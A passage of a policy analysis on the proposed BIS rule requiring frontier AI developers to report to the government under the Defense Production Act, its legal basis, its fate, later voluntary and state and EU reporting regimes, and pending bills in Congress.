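- President Trump has used it since 2025 for minerals and energy, and in October 2026 CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* reported a plan to use it for petrol and diesel.

Bullock also mentions presidents blocking Chinese purchases of American semiconductor companies. These examples are less useful because the Congressional Research Service treats the review of foreign investment as separate from the rest of the Act.

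These uses show that "national defense" covers far more than weapons, but nearly all of them were attempts to increase or redirect the supply of something, so they don't show that the government may require reports indefinitely. The reply to critics on that point depends on the wording of section 705, and no court has decided whether that wording authorises a rule like this one.

A challenger might have invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts are sceptical when an agency claims vast powers under an ambiguous law. The doctrine seems a poor fit for a reporting duty that would have applied to so few companies. A court would have found it easier to uphold the reporting requirement and strike down a particular question to companies that had nothing to do with the defence industry.

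### Who could have sued

Federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered, or is about to suffer, a concrete injury. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation had no training run to report, so Bullock expected that any lawsuit would have to come from one of the developers the rule covered. A trade association could have sued on behalf of a covered member, but the large technology associations had not even asked BIS to withdraw the rule.

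The developers that commented had little reason to sue. None had opposed mandatory reporting, and they had already promised to share similar information with the government voluntarily. A lawsuit would probably have cost a company more than the reports, and its lawyers would have had to argue in public that the government should not see its safety tests. Without a lawsuit, the rule's legality might have stayed unsettled for years, until BIS asked for something that a company badly wanted to withhold.

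### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

In February 2026 the Trump administration threatened the AI developer Anthropic with a much more coercive part of the Act. Anthropic did not want the military to use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until that Friday to let the armed forces use its technology without restrictions, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). If it refused, the Pentagon might invoke the DPA.

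In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) takes the view that Hegseth was probably relying on Title I. Title I lets the government put its orders ahead of a company's other orders. It also has broader and largely untested language on making companies accept contracts and on allocating services. Biden had used only the information-gathering power in Title VII.

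Rozenshtein thought that Biden's use of the Act would make it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. But the strength of the government's case also depended on what it demanded. It had a plausible claim to the existing Claude on different contract terms, but a weaker one to a Claude retrained without its safeguards. The retrained model looks like a new product, and Baker had found that the Act does not clearly let the government demand products a company doesn't already make. Baker also thought section 705 was clear, so a lawyer could agree with him on both points and conclude that the 2024 reports were lawful but that forced retraining would not be.

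Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the threat by that Friday. It chose instead to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ban its products across the government, so the courts again had no chance to rule on the DPA.

The episode gives limited support to the critics' policy argument that a president who stretches the Act sets an example for successors with other aims. Title I has been in the Act since 1950, and Hegseth could have made the same threat if Biden had never asked for reports. Republicans had earlier called Biden's reports "overreach", but this time the Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim accused Hegseth of misusing the Act. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) quotes their warning that he would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it.

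### An authority that keeps expiring

The Center for AI Policy urged Congress to authorise the reports explicitly. Bullock thought the rule was already lawful, but said that in an ideal world Congress would pass such a law. A specific statute would have settled most of the dispute about section 705. It could also have required the reports regardless of the next president's views or the DPA's expiry dates.

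Most of the Act is temporary, and section 705 is not among the four permanent provisions listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The temporary provisions expired on 30 September 2025. On 12 November, President Trump signed a stopgap funding law that revived them until 30 January 2026. If the proposed rule had been in force, companies' notifications would have been due on 15 October 2025, during the lapse, when BIS's authority to demand them would have been doubtful.

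Congress has since extended the Act twice more. The annual defence authorisation law of December 2025 moved the expiry date to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Another stopgap law moved it to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). Trump signed that law on 2 September (Smith, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*, 2026). Section 705 was therefore still in force on 5 December 2026. H.R. 7688 would extend the Act to 2031. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to none in April, but it had no Senate companion by mid-August.

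## What became of the rule and what developers report now

President Trump revoked EO 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office and about three months after BIS stopped taking comments. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which directed his advisers and the agencies to review everything the government had done under the old order. It required agency heads to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. The proposed rule was an obvious candidate for such action, but BIS seems never to have announced a decision on it.

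### The rule's formal status

Revoking EO 14110 did not in itself withdraw the proposal, which BIS could in principle have finished under its older survey power. The rule also stayed for a while on the Unified Agenda, the government's twice-yearly list of pending regulations. The second Trump administration published its first edition of the agenda in September 2025, and Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* lists the AI reporting rule under "Final Rule Stage".

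According to the Congressional Research Service's *Second Trump Administration Releases First Unified Agenda, Listing Upcoming Regulations* (2025), that heading is for final actions that an agency expects to take within 12 months, but listing a rule does not commit the agency to finishing it. Agencies also had a reason to leave old rules on the list, because under another Trump order they generally cannot issue a regulation missing from the latest agenda unless the White House budget director approves it in writing. BIS may have listed the rule only to keep the option of issuing it later.

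The rule does not appear among BIS's priorities for the 2026 fiscal year. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* lists three priorities for BIS: new export controls on AI technology, a process for adding copper products to tariffs, and looser export controls on drones. BIS also planned to amend the industrial-base regulations that would have included § 702.7, but the only example the department gave was the copper process.

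BIS has apparently published neither a final rule nor a notice of withdrawal. It is unclear whether the rulemaking, RIN 0694-AJ55, was still formally open in December 2026. Either way, no company has to report under it.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was a separate BIS rule. According to GAO, Congress's audit office, it required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models. BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule and stopped enforcing it. However, the rule was still in the regulations in mid-2026, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026).

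### Whether the government needs to compel reports

Without the rule, the US government has relied mainly on developers to share information voluntarily. The main argument for this approach is that a willing company can show far more than a questionnaire would reveal. METR, which had commented on the BIS proposal, studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic shared unreleased models' benchmark scores and internal data on training, and let its researchers explain the figures.

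METR even learned the results of informal polls on Slack. In October, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Still, it seems unlikely that a company's lawyers would include such an estimate in a compulsory filing.

Voluntary arrangements can also take up new subjects quickly. In 2024, METR suggested that BIS ask companies how much their employees expected AI progress to speed up. The draft rule was worded loosely enough to allow the question, but BIS would have had to finalize the rule before asking it. METR was able to investigate the subject as soon as a company agreed.

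The first argument for mandatory reporting is that voluntary reviews leave out companies that don't agree to them. METR's study covered only Anthropic, which could still decline individual requests. Anthropic also had a say over what METR published. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined another part of Anthropic's safety reporting for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of that review, but did neither. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

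Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers go faster. Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The risk of helping other developers is a good reason to keep the details from the public, but a much weaker reason to keep them from BIS, which does not compete with Anthropic and whose officials can go to prison for leaking survey responses. Anthropic would have had to trust BIS to store the details securely, a concern many commenters raised in 2024.

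So the public would have learned even less from the BIS rule than it learned from METR. The government would probably have learned more, and it would have heard from every developer above the threshold.

### The 2026 framework and the withdrawn models

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before release. The order includes a disclaimer that it does not create a licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice.

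The administration has a fair answer on paper, because the order does not require a licence, meaning permission that a company must obtain before it acts. The government intervened against particular models and let Anthropic bring them back within three weeks.

Conner's description nevertheless fits the incentives better. A developer that has seen a competitor lose its best products for 19 days is unlikely to treat a request for early access as optional. In some ways the arrangement is harder on developers than a licensing law would be, because a law would normally have published criteria and a way to appeal. In October the administration had still not released the framework, and Conner could not tell which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. In early November the administration was refusing to release information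 about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

In 2024, lawyers expected BIS to use companies' reports to write export controls. But the Commerce Department had no standing system of reports when it later used export controls against a developer. The public record does not show whether better information would have made the intervention narrower, unnecessary or earlier.

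The 2026 framework would also give the government information later than the BIS rule would have. BIS would have learned of a large training run before it began, whether or not the developer meant to sell the model. Access "before release" comes after most of the training, and a developer may never release a model that its own staff use every day. METR found it useful to know the date a model became available to most Anthropic employees, because staff can use a model for months before its launch.

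### A test of self-reporting

METR read both the public version and a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. This allows an unusually direct test of what a company tells outsiders when it chooses the wording itself.

In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that it seemed "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

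The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy also used a factor of two as its threshold. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the company had crossed its early-warning threshold by then.

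METR's measurement is imprecise. Most of its team concluded that in October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Their main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's baseline also differs from the one in Anthropic's policy. The finding therefore does not prove that the August figure was wrong, but it does show that Anthropic told the public less about its doubts than it had written down privately, on the question that decided whether it had crossed its own threshold.

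The BIS rule might not have prevented this, because a company could have sent BIS the same sentence. Section 705 lets the government inspect a company's records, so BIS could have asked for the private version, but an official would have had to suspect that it existed and know which indicator to check. METR found the gap because it had both versions, along with staff who could do the calculation. The episode is better evidence for outside checking than for compulsory reports. Compulsion would help mainly by preventing the company from turning the checkers away.

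In early November, according to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, five days after METR published its report, Anthropic stated in an amended S-1 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The risk of lawsuits for misleading investors in an S-1 may have encouraged candour. METR's report and three more months of progress may have done so too, which makes it hard to credit any one of them.

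### What state and European law requires

State and European Union laws require developers to report some information, but not to the federal government. California, New York and Illinois have all passed frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The duties in the EU's AI Act have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

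| | Who has to report | Compulsory? | What they report, and when | Cluster owners? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed BIS rule (never in force) | US persons planning a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a very large cluster | Yes | Plans for the next six months, every quarter; answers to BIS's questions within 30 days | Yes |
| Federal framework under EO 14409 | Developers of leading models; criteria unpublished | Not on paper | Access to models up to 30 days before release | No known duty |
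| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Yes | Public report with each new model; critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers also publish a safety framework and send summaries of risks from internal use, by default every three months | No |
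| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Mainly developers of models above 10^26 operations with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Yes | Public safety framework; safety incidents within 72 hours | No |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with more duties for models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations | Yes | Technical documentation on request. For systemic-risk models, also notice within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing that they will, and serious incidents without undue delay | No |

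Both states use the 10^26 threshold from the BIS proposal. California's SB 53 also settles a question that BIS had left open. It counts the compute for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together with the original training run, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by treating them as separate runs. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, compared with $10,000 under the DPA.

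BIS would still not have received most of the information it wanted under the state laws. They require developers to publish general accounts of their safety practices and to report serious incidents. BIS would have asked for confidential information before any incident occurred, including red-teaming results and details of how a company protects its model weights. California's summaries of internal risks come closest to this. Apart from the BIS rule, they are also the only item in the table that clearly provides regular information about models a developer uses but has not released.

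The nearest current equivalent to the proposal's advance notice is in EU law. Larkfield, the hypothetical company that decides in March on a training run starting on 1 August, would have notified BIS by 15 April under the proposal. If it meant to sell the model in Europe, it would have to notify the European Commission by about the middle of August, because it would know how much compute it planned to use by the time the run started. The Commission might argue that the company knew this in March and should have notified it sooner. The EU threshold is also ten times lower than the proposal's, so it covers many more models. An American developer may therefore have to notify the Commission of a training run that it has no general duty to report to the US government.

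Nothing has replaced the reports on computing clusters. A cloud company that owns 100,000 advanced chips but trains no models of its own does not have to report them under any of the four later regimes in the table. The cluster reports were the part of the BIS rule that could have helped the government notice a developer that failed to report a training run.

### Proposals before Congress

On 4 December 2026, three major proposals for regulating frontier AI were before Congress, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). If enacted, each would set up evaluations of advanced models and a regulator inside the Commerce Department.

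The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed list of reports. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it with Lori Trahan and others in July as H.R. 9925. That version would require model cards (short documents on what a model can do and how its developer tested it), risk-management frameworks, independent audits, continuing assessments and reports of serious incidents. The duties would vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill.

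Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so they would have to give the regulator whatever information it needed to decide. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where the evaluators could learn things that a company had not thought, or not wanted, to write down. That act is still a discussion draft and appears to be the bill announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

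In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, made a narrower proposal that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Under that proposal, Anthropic would have had to tell the government about this use of AI, on which its public and private reports differed in August.
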